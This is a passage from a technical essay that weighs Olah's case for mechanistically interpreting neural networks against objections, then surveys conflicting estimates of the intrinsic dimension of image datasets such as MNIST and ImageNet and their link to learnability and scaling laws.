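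The 95.3 per cent proof saves more work as the list gets longer. Each extra number multiplies the possible inputs by 64, whereas the proof's length grows with the square of the list's length. Going from four numbers to twenty would increase the possible inputs from 17 million to about 10^36, but would make the proof only about 25 times as long. The guarantee might well be weaker for longer lists. Even so, this is the kind of case Olah's argument depends on, where knowledge of the mechanism replaces an exponential search.

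The fall from 95.3 to 70.2 per cent reveals a weakness in the analogy with ordinary programs, which don't usually depend on thousands of small errors not adding up. A proof has to cover the case where whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. In these networks the omitted parts are small and mostly harmless, but their worst-case effect compounds from one matrix to the next. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the largest possible error was orders of magnitude above the actual one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

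### Splitting memory into variables

A line of code such as y = x + 5 means little unless you know what x and y stand for. Olah points out that a parameter has the same problem. It only specifies how one activation affects a later one, so you have to understand both activations before you can understand the parameter.

The curse of dimensionality reappears in a network's activations. A layer with 1,000 neurons, each with ten distinguishable levels, has 10^1,000 possible states, far too many to examine one by one. Computer memory also has a vast number of possible states, but programmers can understand it by dividing it into variables, such as a date or an account balance, and working out what each one means. If the same were possible for the 1,000 neurons, there would be only 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 levels to interpret. But this works only if the meaning of each part doesn't depend on the values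 of all the others.

Olah therefore thinks it is essential to split activations into parts that people can understand separately. He considers this more basic than modularity, the division of a program into self-contained functions. A program written as one giant function would be hard to read, but he finds the idea of a program without coherent variables "terrifying". If the split succeeded, each parameter would connect two features with known meanings, so people could understand that parameter on its own.

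He allows for some exceptions, such as transformers with only attention layers, whose operations are linear enough to describe directly in terms of inputs and outputs, without interpreting the activations in between. Gross and colleagues studied networks of this kind, so their success is not evidence that the split is possible in general.

Single neurons are the obvious candidates for variables. Olah compares them to bytes, since a processor that works on whole bytes encourages programmers to keep related information in the same byte. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, write that if every neuron stood for one concept, interpreting a network would be as tractable as describing all its neurons and their connections. However, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis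 that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Features would then correspond to combinations of neurons, and researchers would have to find those combinations before they could read the network's variables.

### Too large or too tangled

Olah concedes that a network may have very many parameters, with hundreds of billions in the largest language models of 2022. He replies that a compiled operating system is also very large, and that people can often understand such programs eventually. He doesn't expect a short explanation or a standard procedure, and thinks that reverse engineering a network will be at least as hard as doing the same for a large, complicated program. The comparison is rather favourable to networks, because people wrote the operating system and divided it into parts they could understand. Ordinary training sets a network's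 parameters, and it selects for accurate outputs whether or not anyone can follow the computation.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a complete description of a network isn't enough to understand it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and people who work in the field understand those lines. After training, they also have all of its millions of weights, yet nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

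Lillicrap and Kording think we lack a compressed description of what a trained network does. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. No such set of rules is known for Go, and each added rule still leaves a lot to learn. They expect image recognition to resemble Go because much of what a recognizer must know consists of particular facts about the world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which no one could derive from a general principle. They report that researchers in 2019 could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not make sense of even the compressed networks.

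Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn instead. This is sensible advice for people who want to build better networks, but you can't tell from the training code which street scenes a particular trained network gets wrong. They also leave open the possibility that people will one day understand a network trained on ImageNet.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks can be described more briefly. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) cites work in which networks kept their performance with a fraction of their weights, and a study in which up to 95 per cent of a model's weights could be guessed from the other 5 per cent. But 5 per cent of 100 million weights is still five million, and a smaller network isn't necessarily easier to understand.

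*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) raises a more abstract objection. One could call the full list of a network's matrices an algorithm, but the paper argues that such a list is not generally informative as one, and that most programs have no much smaller description. The second claim holds because there are 2^n programs of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one program in a thousand can have one. However, training fits regularities in data, so trained networks are not a random selection of programs, and we can infer little from the counting argument about how far they compress.

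AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that much of a model's complexity exists to handle rare cases that no simple rule covers, so a summary that leaves out the complexity will fail in those cases, which are often where the risks are. The article also doubts that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to a paragraph, but Olah never promised that, so this objection doesn't apply to him.

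*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post, goes further and suggests that the behaviour of an advanced AI system in its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the most efficient way to predict it would generally be to run the system in that exact environment. This may be true of long interactions with a complicated world. Even so, people may still be able to establish some things about a network over all its inputs without running them all, as Gross and colleagues did for their toy transformers.

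Size and tangling can also make each other worse. Suppose a layer with 20 dimensions has to represent 100 features. At most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another, so some features must overlap. Each overlap acts like a connection between two features, even if they are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections interference weights. In a note they describe as very preliminary, they suggest that such weights may be "the fundamental bottleneck" for understanding a model as a whole rather than one example at a time. If so, finding the right features would not be enough, because the connections between them would still mix real mechanisms with noise.

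Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for this problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as direct connections between units such as input tokens (words or pieces of words), features and output tokens. Each pair of units had its own connection, which made about 331 million connections in total. Some were plainly noise. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favoured "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

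Turner and colleagues removed the 70 per cent of connections that least affected the output and lost almost no accuracy. But when they kept only about 1 per cent, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, performance became much worse. In a random sample, nearly half of the connections improved the predictions on average, so removing only the useless and harmful ones would still leave tens of millions to interpret in a model that is very small by current standards. They suspect that this is partly due to the choice of units, and that a better way of dividing up the same model might need far fewer connections.

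## How many dimensions natural images have

The count of 260 dimensions for a scene with ten objects was partly a guess. Researchers have also tried to measure the number of dimensions from large collections of realistic images, but their results disagree badly, mostly because of the methods they used. For MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, published estimates include 7, 13, 38, 130 and 152.

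### Measuring distances to neighbours

If points are spread evenly over a manifold, the number of neighbours within a distance r of a point grows as r^d, where d is the manifold's dimension. Doubling r therefore doubles the number on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by eight in a solid block. With enough points, you can work out d from how quickly the number grows with r, without knowing the manifold's shape.

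The statisticians Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel built an estimator on this idea in 2005, and Pope and colleagues applied it to images in 2021. Take one image x, and let T_j be the pixel-by-pixel distance to its jth nearest neighbour in the dataset. With k neighbours, the estimate at x is

d(x) = (k − 1) / [log(T_k/T_1) + log(T_k/T_2) + … + log(T_k/T_(k−1))]

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances of 1.0, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0. The three logarithms are 0.69, 0.43 and 0.22, which add up to 1.35, so the estimate is 3 / 1.35, or about 2.2. If the distances are instead 10.0, 10.3, 10.6 and 11.0, the logarithms add up to only 0.20, and the estimate is about 15. In many dimensions a slightly larger ball holds many more points, so a point's nearest neighbours are all at almost the same distance from it.

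The formula assumes that the density of points is constant around x, which is closer to true in a small neighbourhood. A small k keeps the neighbourhood small, but the estimate is then erratic because it depends on only two or three ratios. Increasing k steadies the estimate but tends to inflate it, so Pope and colleagues report results for several values of k.

To get one figure for a whole dataset, they average the inverses of the local estimates and then invert the result. This gives lower estimates more weight. For an even mixture of the one-disc and two-disc pictures, which have four and eight dimensions, perfect local estimates would give 5.3 rather than the ordinary average of 6.

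### The first estimates for photographs

Nobody knows the true dimension of a collection of photographs, so Pope and colleagues first tested the estimator on generated images whose dimension they could limit. They used BigGAN, which turns 128 latent coordinates into a picture. To generate pictures of basenjis, a dog breed, they set all but ten of the coordinates to zero and gave those ten random values. The generator can't add dimensions, so these pictures vary in at most ten ways. As the number of pictures grew, the estimates settled around ten. For some other subjects, such as coffee, they stayed below ten at every k, perhaps because those pictures vary in fewer ways.

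Pope and colleagues then estimated the dimension of seven well-known datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CelebA contains celebrity faces, and MS-COCO contains everyday scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in 10 and 100 categories, respectively.

| Dataset | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
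| CelebA | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

The highest estimate of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension is 43, less than 0.03 per cent of the ambient dimension of 150,528. Pope and colleagues conclude that natural images have very low intrinsic dimension relative to their number of pixels.

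The datasets mostly fall in the order one would expect, with digits lowest and varied photographs highest. Pope and colleagues say that this order doesn't depend on k, which is nearly right, although CelebA overtakes CIFAR-100 at k = 10. Image size doesn't explain the order either. When they resized four of the datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and took two categories at a time, MNIST still had the lowest dimension and ImageNet the highest, at 15 to 22.

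Other distance-based methods give very different figures for the same pictures. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues got 96 from GeoMLE, 11 from TwoNN, and 7 from a method that measures distances along a graph of neighbouring images. They preferred Levina and Bickel's estimator because the other three were all far from ten on the basenji pictures. But if photographs have a hundred dimensions, we can't choose a method from a test with ten. GeoMLE overestimated the dimension of the basenji pictures but did well on cubes with many dimensions.

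### Why these estimates run low

The formula needs small neighbourhoods, and in many dimensions no realistic dataset has them. Suppose n points evenly fill a d-dimensional cube of width 1. A smaller cube that holds k of them has a width of about

(k/n)^(1/d).

With a million points and k = 10, this is 0.06 in four dimensions, 0.56 in 20 dimensions and 0.89 in 100. In 100 dimensions, a point's ten nearest neighbours are therefore spread across most of the cube's width. A ball large enough to contain them extends beyond the data on many sides into empty space. As the ball grows, the count rises more slowly than r^d, so the estimated dimension is too low. The same problem occurs on a closed surface such as a sphere, even though it has no edges, because few new points remain once the ball covers much of the surface.

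Shrinking the neighbourhood to a tenth of the cube's width takes about k × 10^d points. For k = 10, that is 100,000 points in four dimensions and 10^21 in twenty. In *LIDL*, Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues (2022) criticise nearest-neighbour methods for this same curse of dimensionality.

The error is easy to miss because collecting more data barely reduces it. In 100 dimensions, going from one million points to ten million shrinks the neighbourhood only from 0.89 to 0.87. The estimates would seem to have settled even though they were still far too low.

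Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, measured the shortfall on artificial images of squares and blurred blobs that varied in exactly 10, 20 or 100 ways. They ran Levina and Bickel's estimator on these images with k = 5 and k = 20.

| True dimension | Estimates for squares | Estimates for blobs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 to 8.5 | 8.7 to 8.9 |
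| 20 | 14.4 to 15.0 | 15.8 to 16.3 |
| 100 | 34.4 to 37.7 | 35.3 to 39.7 |

The estimates are only slightly low for images with ten dimensions, where Pope and colleagues had tested the method, but they are less than half the true number for images with 100. The same estimator gives 26 to 43 for ImageNet, which is about what it gives for some images that do have 100 dimensions. This doesn't show that ImageNet has 100, because it has more pictures and they are much more complex, but the estimate doesn't rule out 100 or 260.

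Two of Pope and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that the estimates are too low. In one, they generated sets of 10,000 basenji pictures, each set with a different number of free latent coordinates. The estimates rose until 64 coordinates were free, but they ranged from 20 to 32, depending on k, both with 64 free and with all 128 free. They may have stopped rising only because the extra coordinates hardly changed the pictures.

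That explanation doesn't work for the other experiment, in which Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10. Each picture has 3,072 values, and in the most extreme version the noise had 2,560 independent dimensions. The noisy dataset therefore had at least that many, but the estimates were between 136 and 197. They attribute the gap to a lack of samples, and note that the variation between the original pictures may still dominate the noise.

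*HomID* (2025) identifies anisotropic geometry as a related weakness of dimension estimators. Data are anisotropic when they vary much more in some directions than in others. Photographs are probably anisotropic, since dimming the lights changes almost every pixel, while a person in the background closing an eye changes only a few. Each change adds a dimension, but the distances between photographs mostly reflect the lighting.

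### Counting the directions that lead off the manifold

One can use a diffusion model to estimate dimension without looking for close neighbours. The model learns the score, which is the direction that increases a noisy image's probability fastest. The score contains the same information as a denoiser, because if the noise has variance σ², adding σ² times the score to the noisy image gives the best guess at the clean one.

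Stanczuk and colleagues prove that as the noise shrinks to zero, the score near the manifold points straight at the nearest point on it. The proof assumes the data lie exactly on a smooth manifold of finite extent, with a density that isn't close to zero anywhere on it.

The disc pictures, which have 6,400 pixels but vary in only four dimensions, show how this reveals the dimension. If we add slight noise to one of them, the score points back towards the family of discs. It has almost no component along the four tangent directions, because a disc that has moved slightly is as realistic as the original. Scores for many noisy copies together span the other 6,396 directions, and subtracting these from 6,400 gives the dimension, four.

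For an image with D values, Stanczuk and colleagues make 4 × D noisy copies, compute the score at each, and put the scores in a matrix. They then calculate the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the scores extend along each of D perpendicular directions. The singular values are large for directions that lead off the manifold and nearly zero for directions along it. They place the cut-off at the largest drop between successive singular values, and the number of values below it is the estimated dimension. The method takes a lot of computation, about 600,000 runs of the network for a single 224 by 224 colour photograph.

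On the squares and blobs, it estimated 11 and 12 dimensions when the true number was 10, 22 and 21 when it was 20, and 100 and 98 when it was 100. On MNIST, its estimates ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. Levina and Bickel's estimator gave only 13 to 14 on MNIST, and local PCA, which fits flat patches to nearby points, gave 38.

Stanczuk and colleagues estimated a dimension for each picture they sampled, and 66 and 152 are the highest estimates for those digits. They chose the maximum because it had given the best results in their experiments. But the highest estimate can come from the picture whose dimension was most overestimated, so 152 is not a typical dimension for a handwritten 9.

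Stanczuk and colleagues checked the MNIST result using autoencoders with different numbers of latent coordinates. Like the β-VAE, these compress and reconstruct pictures. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 14 coordinates and levelled off near 152. They take this as evidence that nearest-neighbour methods underestimate the dimension, and advise caution about Pope and colleagues' figures.

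### Measuring how density changes with noise

In *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) tested the method of Stanczuk and colleagues on their own data, with a different type of diffusion model and the same network they used for their own method. Used as proposed, the method tended to return almost the full ambient dimension. Choosing the noise level automatically improved its results considerably. The good results on squares and blobs may therefore have depended on a well-trained network and a suitable noise level.

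Their own estimator, FLIPD, uses the rate at which density changes with noise. Imagine points on a sheet of paper in a room. Adding noise of standard deviation σ to the points gives the sheet a thickness proportional to σ. Halving σ halves the thickness, so the density at the sheet doubles. If the points lie along a thread instead, the noise turns it into a tube. Halving σ then shrinks the tube's cross-section to a quarter, and the density quadruples. In general, noise spreads a d-dimensional manifold in D − d directions, so when σ is small,

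log density ≈ −(D − d) × log σ + constant.

Plotting log density against log σ therefore gives a line with a slope of d − D. The estimator in *LIDL* finds this slope by training a separate generative model for each of several noise levels. FLIPD needs only one diffusion model, because the score s contains enough information to compute the slope directly. For diffusion models that add noise without rescaling the image, the formula is

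FLIPD(x) = D + σ² × (tr ∇s(x) + ‖s(x)‖²).

The trace, tr ∇s(x), adds up how quickly the score changes along each axis. On a flat manifold with even density, the score is zero at x and stays zero along the manifold, but a small step off the manifold produces a score that points back with a strength of 1/σ² per unit of distance. The D − d directions off the manifold therefore give a trace of −(D − d)/σ², and the formula gives D − (D − d) = d. For a disc picture, that is 6,400 − 6,396 = 4. Kamkari and colleagues prove that the slope is right for flat manifolds in the limit of zero noise, even when the density is uneven, and conjecture that it is also right for curved ones.

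They tested FLIPD on artificial datasets of known dimension, most of which mixed several manifolds. The table gives the average absolute error of four methods.

| True dimensions | Ambient dimension | FLIPD | Stanczuk and colleagues' method | *LIDL*'s method | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 21.9 |
| 10, 30 and 90 | 100 | 1.3 | 61.6 | 8.5 | 20.1 |
| 10, 25 and 50, curved | 100 | 3.9 | 74.2 | 18.6 | 6.8 |
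| 10, 80 and 200 | 800 | 14.3 | 715 | 120 | 0.01 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 12.8 | 100 | 24.9 | 219 |

FLIPD's estimates were never far off, and it always ranked the parts of a mixture correctly by dimension. Local PCA was almost perfect on one dataset made of flat pieces but off by 219 dimensions on another.

Kamkari and colleagues first estimated the dimension of images with simple, fully connected networks. Their estimates averaged about 130 for MNIST and about 170 for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of equally small pictures of clothing. The MNIST average is at least ten times the estimate Pope and colleagues reported.

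Both figures depend on the choice of noise level. When the noise is almost zero, the network's score is unstable and the estimates are unreliable. On artificial data, the curve of estimates against noise level soon bends and flattens near the true dimension. Kamkari and colleagues use software to find this bend, and they also found one for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

The fully connected networks couldn't generate good pictures for more complex datasets, so Kamkari and colleagues switched to UNets, a standard architecture for image diffusion models. With UNets, the automatic search for a bend no longer gave sensible estimates of the dimension, and they had to set the noise level by hand. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a number, because the dimension is a property of the images and shouldn't change with the network used to measure it.

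FLIPD's estimates were more reliable for ranking images. Within each of four datasets, FLIPD with UNets ranked images in much the same order as their compressed PNG file sizes did, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.88. For local PCA, the correlations ranged from 0.41 down to about zero. FLIPD is also fast enough for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which works with pictures of 786,432 values. It took 0.2 seconds per image, while the method of Stanczuk and colleagues would have taken more than two and a half hours. The images with the highest estimates looked more complex than those with the lowest. But a rank correlation stays the same if every estimate is ten times too high, so we can use these results to judge which images have more dimensions, but not how many they have.

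### Dimension depends on scale

The dimension of a dataset can also have more than one reasonable value. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with the surface of a doughnut, which has two dimensions. FLIPD gives two when the noise is slight. With more noise, the doughnut's thickness no longer matters, and FLIPD gives one, as it would for a thin hoop.

Another of their examples is a ten-dimensional cloud of points with a Gaussian distribution. The variance is 1,000 in four directions, 1 in three more, and 0.0001 in the last three. At the centre of such a cloud, one can calculate exactly what FLIPD should return. A direction with variance v contributes

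v / (v + σ²)

to the estimate, so it counts almost fully if it varies much more than the noise and hardly at all if it varies much less. The total is about 10 at σ = 0.001, about 7 at σ = 0.1 and about 4 at σ = 5. Ten is the right answer in the strict sense, but someone who doesn't care about differences of a hundredth of a unit could reasonably say seven.

Camera noise makes every pixel vary slightly and independently, so at the finest scale raw photographs may have as many dimensions as they have pixel values. People who ask how many ways a street scene can vary usually want a count that excludes this noise. Any lower figure leaves out variation below some threshold, which a diffusion method sets through its noise level. For nearest-neighbour methods, the distance between neighbouring images plays a similar role. In a sparse dataset this distance is large, so small variations have little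 influence on the estimate. This may explain part of the gap between the estimates of 13 and 130 for MNIST, in addition to the bias from having too few samples.

### Harder tests

Artificial datasets of known dimension tend to be much simpler than photographs. Those in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) have between 1 and 70 dimensions, and each data point consists of at most 96 numbers. Good results on them are weak evidence that a method for estimating dimension works on photographs.

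Tempczyk, Filipiak and colleagues (2026) therefore designed harder tests in *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*. They converted the same manifold into several forms to compare networks built for different kinds of data on equal terms. They also made harder versions of popular datasets, each aimed at particular properties of manifolds.

In further tests, they changed a dataset's dimension by a known amount, even where the dimension itself was unknown. For example, adding a small, soft-edged square to every photograph in a collection should raise the dimension by three if the square's horizontal position, vertical position and brightness all vary independently of the photograph. If the estimated dimension rises by ten instead, at least one of the estimates made before and after adding the square must be wrong, whatever the original dimension was.

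Tempczyk and colleagues report that an estimator's accuracy on simple manifolds doesn't carry over from one kind of data to another, and that the leading methods fail when tests target their weaknesses. FLIPD's small errors on artificial data are therefore not a good reason to trust its estimate of 130 dimensions for MNIST. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that common estimators also fail to track the true dimension of the activations inside networks.

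### A universal estimator

Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, return to distances between neighbours. The most accurate version of their estimator, L2N2, uses only the distances R₁ and R₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. It averages

L = −log(log(R₂/R₁))

over all the points. Ong and colleagues prove that as the number of points grows without limit, this average approaches log d + 0.577, so one can subtract 0.577 and take the exponential to get the dimension. The estimator is universal in the sense that this holds for any distribution of the data on the manifold, within some conditions. The points must be independent samples from a smooth manifold, and their density must be neither unboundedly high nor arbitrarily close to zero.

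A universal estimator can still be wrong when samples are small. Ong and colleagues note that Levina and Bickel's estimator also approaches the true dimension for any such distribution, but it still gave less than 40 for images with a hundred dimensions. To correct for limited data, Ong and colleagues generate Gaussian clouds with a known dimension and a given number of points, and adjust the two constants in their formula until the formula fits these clouds.

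On 24 benchmark manifolds with 2,500 points each, L2N2 had an average error of 10.0 per cent, compared with 11.0 for the next best method and 16.0 for Levina and Bickel's. It also recovered the dimension of spheres with 10 to 40 dimensions, while the older nearest-neighbour methods gave estimates that were increasingly too low as the dimension rose. This is a real improvement, but at dimensions that are modest compared with 130.

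The correction also depends on a guess about the dimension being estimated. For MNIST and CIFAR-100, Ong and colleagues fitted the constants to point clouds of 10 to 40 dimensions. If a handwritten digit can vary in more than a hundred ways, they used the estimator far outside the range they had fitted it for. L2N2 gave higher estimates than TwoNN and a related method for both datasets, but its estimates for single MNIST digits still fell between 13 and 31.

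Ong and colleagues also trained autoencoders on MNIST to check their estimates. They found that using more latent coordinates than L2N2's estimate brought no further improvement, whereas Stanczuk and colleagues saw improvement up to about 150. Ong and colleagues used small, fully connected networks on one digit at a time and tried only 13 to 31 coordinates. Stanczuk and colleagues used convolutional networks based on a diffusion model's UNet and trained each for 36 hours. A weak autoencoder may stop improving because it can't make use of more coordinates, even when the pictures vary in more ways. The point where the error levels off therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as the images, so neither check is conclusive.

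### What survives the disagreement

| Dataset | Method | Estimate | Known bias or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Levina and Bickel's, in Pope and colleagues | 7 to 13 | Too low when the true dimension is high |
| MNIST, single digits | L2N2, in Ong and colleagues | Between 13 and 31 | Adjusted for 10 to 40 dimensions |
| MNIST, single digits | Score directions, in Stanczuk and colleagues | 66 to 152 | Maximum over pictures; sensitive to noise level |
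| MNIST | FLIPD, in Kamkari and colleagues | About 130 | Depends on the network; no sensible automatic estimate with UNets |
| Fashion-MNIST | FLIPD, in Kamkari and colleagues | About 170 | Same as for MNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | Levina and Bickel's, in Pope and colleagues | 13 to 26 | Too low when the true dimension is high |
| CIFAR-10 | GeoMLE, in Pope and colleagues | 96 | Far too high on ten-dimensional generated pictures |
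| ImageNet | Levina and Bickel's, in Pope and colleagues | 26 to 43 | Too low when the true dimension is high |

Estimates for varied photographs such as those in ImageNet disagree, but even the lowest, 26 dimensions, is too many to try every combination on a fine grid, and the method behind it tends to underestimate. The measurements support Olah to that extent, although none of them gives a reliable figure for the number of dimensions.

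For MNIST, the choice of estimate determines whether checking the whole manifold is feasible. If the digits had 13 dimensions and someone had coordinates for them, a computer that evaluates a network a billion times a second could cover the manifold at ten steps per dimension in under three hours. With 130 dimensions, it would need 10^121 seconds. The diffusion estimates are probably closer to the truth, because nearest-neighbour methods underestimate the dimension for a well-understood reason. However, FLIPD's result is sensitive to the network used, so the exact figure is uncertain.

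The claim that images have far fewer dimensions than pixel values is also fairly well supported, at least if we ignore variation as small as camera noise. FLIPD's average for MNIST is about a sixth of the 784 pixels, a much smaller reduction than Pope and colleagues found. There is no comparable estimate from a diffusion model for ImageNet, but even if the true dimension were a hundred times Pope and colleagues' estimate of 43, it would still be less than 3 per cent of the number of pixel values.

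Comparisons between images are more reliable than the absolute numbers. Most methods give higher estimates for complex pictures than for simple ones, although TwoNN gave 15 for MNIST and only 11 for CIFAR-10, whose images are more complex. The dimension also varies within a dataset. Even in one as uniform as MNIST, some digits can vary in more ways than others.

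## Whether low dimension explains why images can be learned

ImageNet contains about a million labelled training photographs, and networks trained on them label most new photographs correctly. That would be surprising if photographs varied in hundreds of ways, because in many results from learning theory the number of examples needed grows exponentially with dimension. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, write that the success of deep learning "would be impossible" without hidden low-dimensional structure. Pope and colleagues note that networks often learn from a few hundred or a few thousand images per category, and they too conclude that the dimension must be very low, which would mean that Olah is wrong about vision.

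For example, a learner that gives each new image the label of the most similar training image does well only if most new images have a training image nearby. In d dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest training image takes 2^d times as many training images.

But by the same reasoning, even the low estimates can't explain on their own why images can be learned. Sampling two points along each axis takes 2^26, or 67 million, examples in 26 dimensions, the lowest estimate for ImageNet, and nearly nine trillion in 43 dimensions. A million photographs don't come close to covering the manifold even if the low estimates are right, so networks must also rely on some other regularity. That regularity might help just as much if the dimension were 300.

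### Experiments that vary the dimension

Pope and colleagues tested how dimension affects learning by using BigGAN to generate pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles. They let 16, 32, 64 or 128 latent coordinates vary and kept all pictures at 32 by 32 pixels. They then trained a standard image classifier to tell the breeds apart, using increasingly large training sets, and measured its error on 1,700 other pictures. The more coordinates varied, the more training pictures the classifier needed to reach a given error.

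Next, they kept all 128 coordinates free and changed only the picture size, from 16 by 16 pixels to 256 by 256. The ambient dimension rose from 768 to 196,608, but the classifier needed about as many examples as before. This is good evidence that extra pixels don't make learning harder if they add no new ways for the pictures to vary.

The evidence on intrinsic dimension is less clear. Pope and colleagues report which datasets need more examples, but not how fast the number grows with dimension. If it grew as 2^d, going from 16 to 128 dimensions would multiply it by about 5 × 10^33, too large an increase for any experiment to measure. Letting more coordinates vary also makes the dogs look more diverse, and a wider range of appearances could require more examples even if the dimension stayed the same.

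Three further experiments gave similar results. In the first, they scaled, shifted, rotated and sheared pictures of letters, and the classifier generally needed more examples as they used more kinds of transformation. In the second, they added noise with 256 to 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10, and noisier versions mostly took more examples to learn, but noise also hides the object, which makes the task harder for a reason unrelated to dimension. In the third, they compared pairs of categories from four ordinary datasets. Datasets with higher estimated dimensions were mostly harder, but some of the curves crossed, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer in difficulty than expected from their estimates. They conclude that dimension matters, but that other factors do too.

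Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, trained six networks on four datasets of ordinary images and seven of medical scans, such as X-rays and MRIs. Within each group, error mostly rose with estimated dimension. But networks did much worse on medical scans than on ordinary images with a similar dimension and the same number of examples, so dimension doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

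Their explanation is that two scans can look almost identical and still need different labels, because a small tumour changes only a few pixels. They measure this with "label sharpness", which for two categories is one divided by the smallest distance between differently labelled images. It was about two and a half times as high for the scans. In their formula, the error is roughly proportional to

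K × n^(−1/d)

where K is the label sharpness and n the number of training images. A higher K multiplies the error by the same factor at every dimension. This could explain why the scans are harder, but not why the logarithm of the error also rose more steeply with dimension for scans.

### Inferring the dimension from learning curves

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, turned the idea into a numerical prediction. As networks grow, their loss, the measure of error that training reduces, often falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

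L ∝ N^(−α).

Sharma and Kaplan derive α from the dimension. Suppose a network approximates a smooth function on a d-dimensional cube by cutting the cube into small cells of width s and fitting a flat piece in each. With N parameters it can fit about N cells, so s is about N^(−1/d). A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², and squaring this gives a loss proportional to s⁴. Therefore

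L ∝ N^(−4/d), or α ≈ 4/d.

Assuming flat pieces is reasonable because ReLU networks compute functions made of them. With ten times as many parameters, the loss falls by 90% in four dimensions, where α is 1, but by only about 20% in 40 dimensions, where α is 0.1.

To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks of various sizes to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They computed 4/α from how the students' loss fell with size, and separately estimated the dimension from distances between neighbours. The two numbers were nearly equal.

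However, they measured the dimension in the activations of the student's last hidden layer, and they define the data manifold as a property of both the data and the task. A classifier can discard whatever doesn't affect the label. If a dog can stand anywhere in a street, its position adds two dimensions to the set of images but perhaps none to the last layer of a network that only has to output "dog". So the activations can have a low dimension even if the set of images, which Olah's argument is about, has a high one.

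For CIFAR-10, Sharma and Kaplan found that 4/α matched the measured dimension well. However, even their smallest networks did better on the training images than on new ones, which makes α harder to measure. The power laws for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN were less clear. For language models, α is about 0.076, so 4/α is about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 dimensions in GPT-2, an early language model.

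The mismatch for language doesn't refute them, because they claim only that α is *at least* about 4/d. If the function has a simple structure, the loss can fall faster than the formula predicts. This also limits what anyone can infer from fast learning. Rearranging the inequality gives

d ≥ 4/α

so a learning curve can suggest that the dimension is at least a certain number, but not that it is low.

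Sharma and Kaplan demonstrated this themselves. They added the outputs of three teachers with three inputs each to get a function of nine inputs. The measured dimension was about nine, but the students' loss fell as fast as expected for three dimensions. When they added a teacher with three inputs to one with six, the loss fell as fast as expected for six. The students could apparently learn each part separately, so the part with the most inputs determined how fast the loss fell. By the same logic, the loss for a function with 300 inputs could fall as fast as for three dimensions if the function were a sum of a hundred three-input parts.

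Later tests also support the formula better on artificial tasks than on real data. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended it from the number of parameters to the number of training examples. They found that their teacher and student networks followed 4/d closely, but describe the relationship for standard image datasets as "less clear". Merging the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, whereas adding noise to CIFAR-10 changed it considerably. They suggest that networks learn the shape of the input data regardless of the labels, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a classifier keeps only what its task requires.

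The conversion from exponent to dimension is also uncertain. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/α instead of 4/α, which gives 26 dimensions for the same language exponent. This formula gives about 5.7 dimensions with the exponent from a later study that balanced model size against data better.

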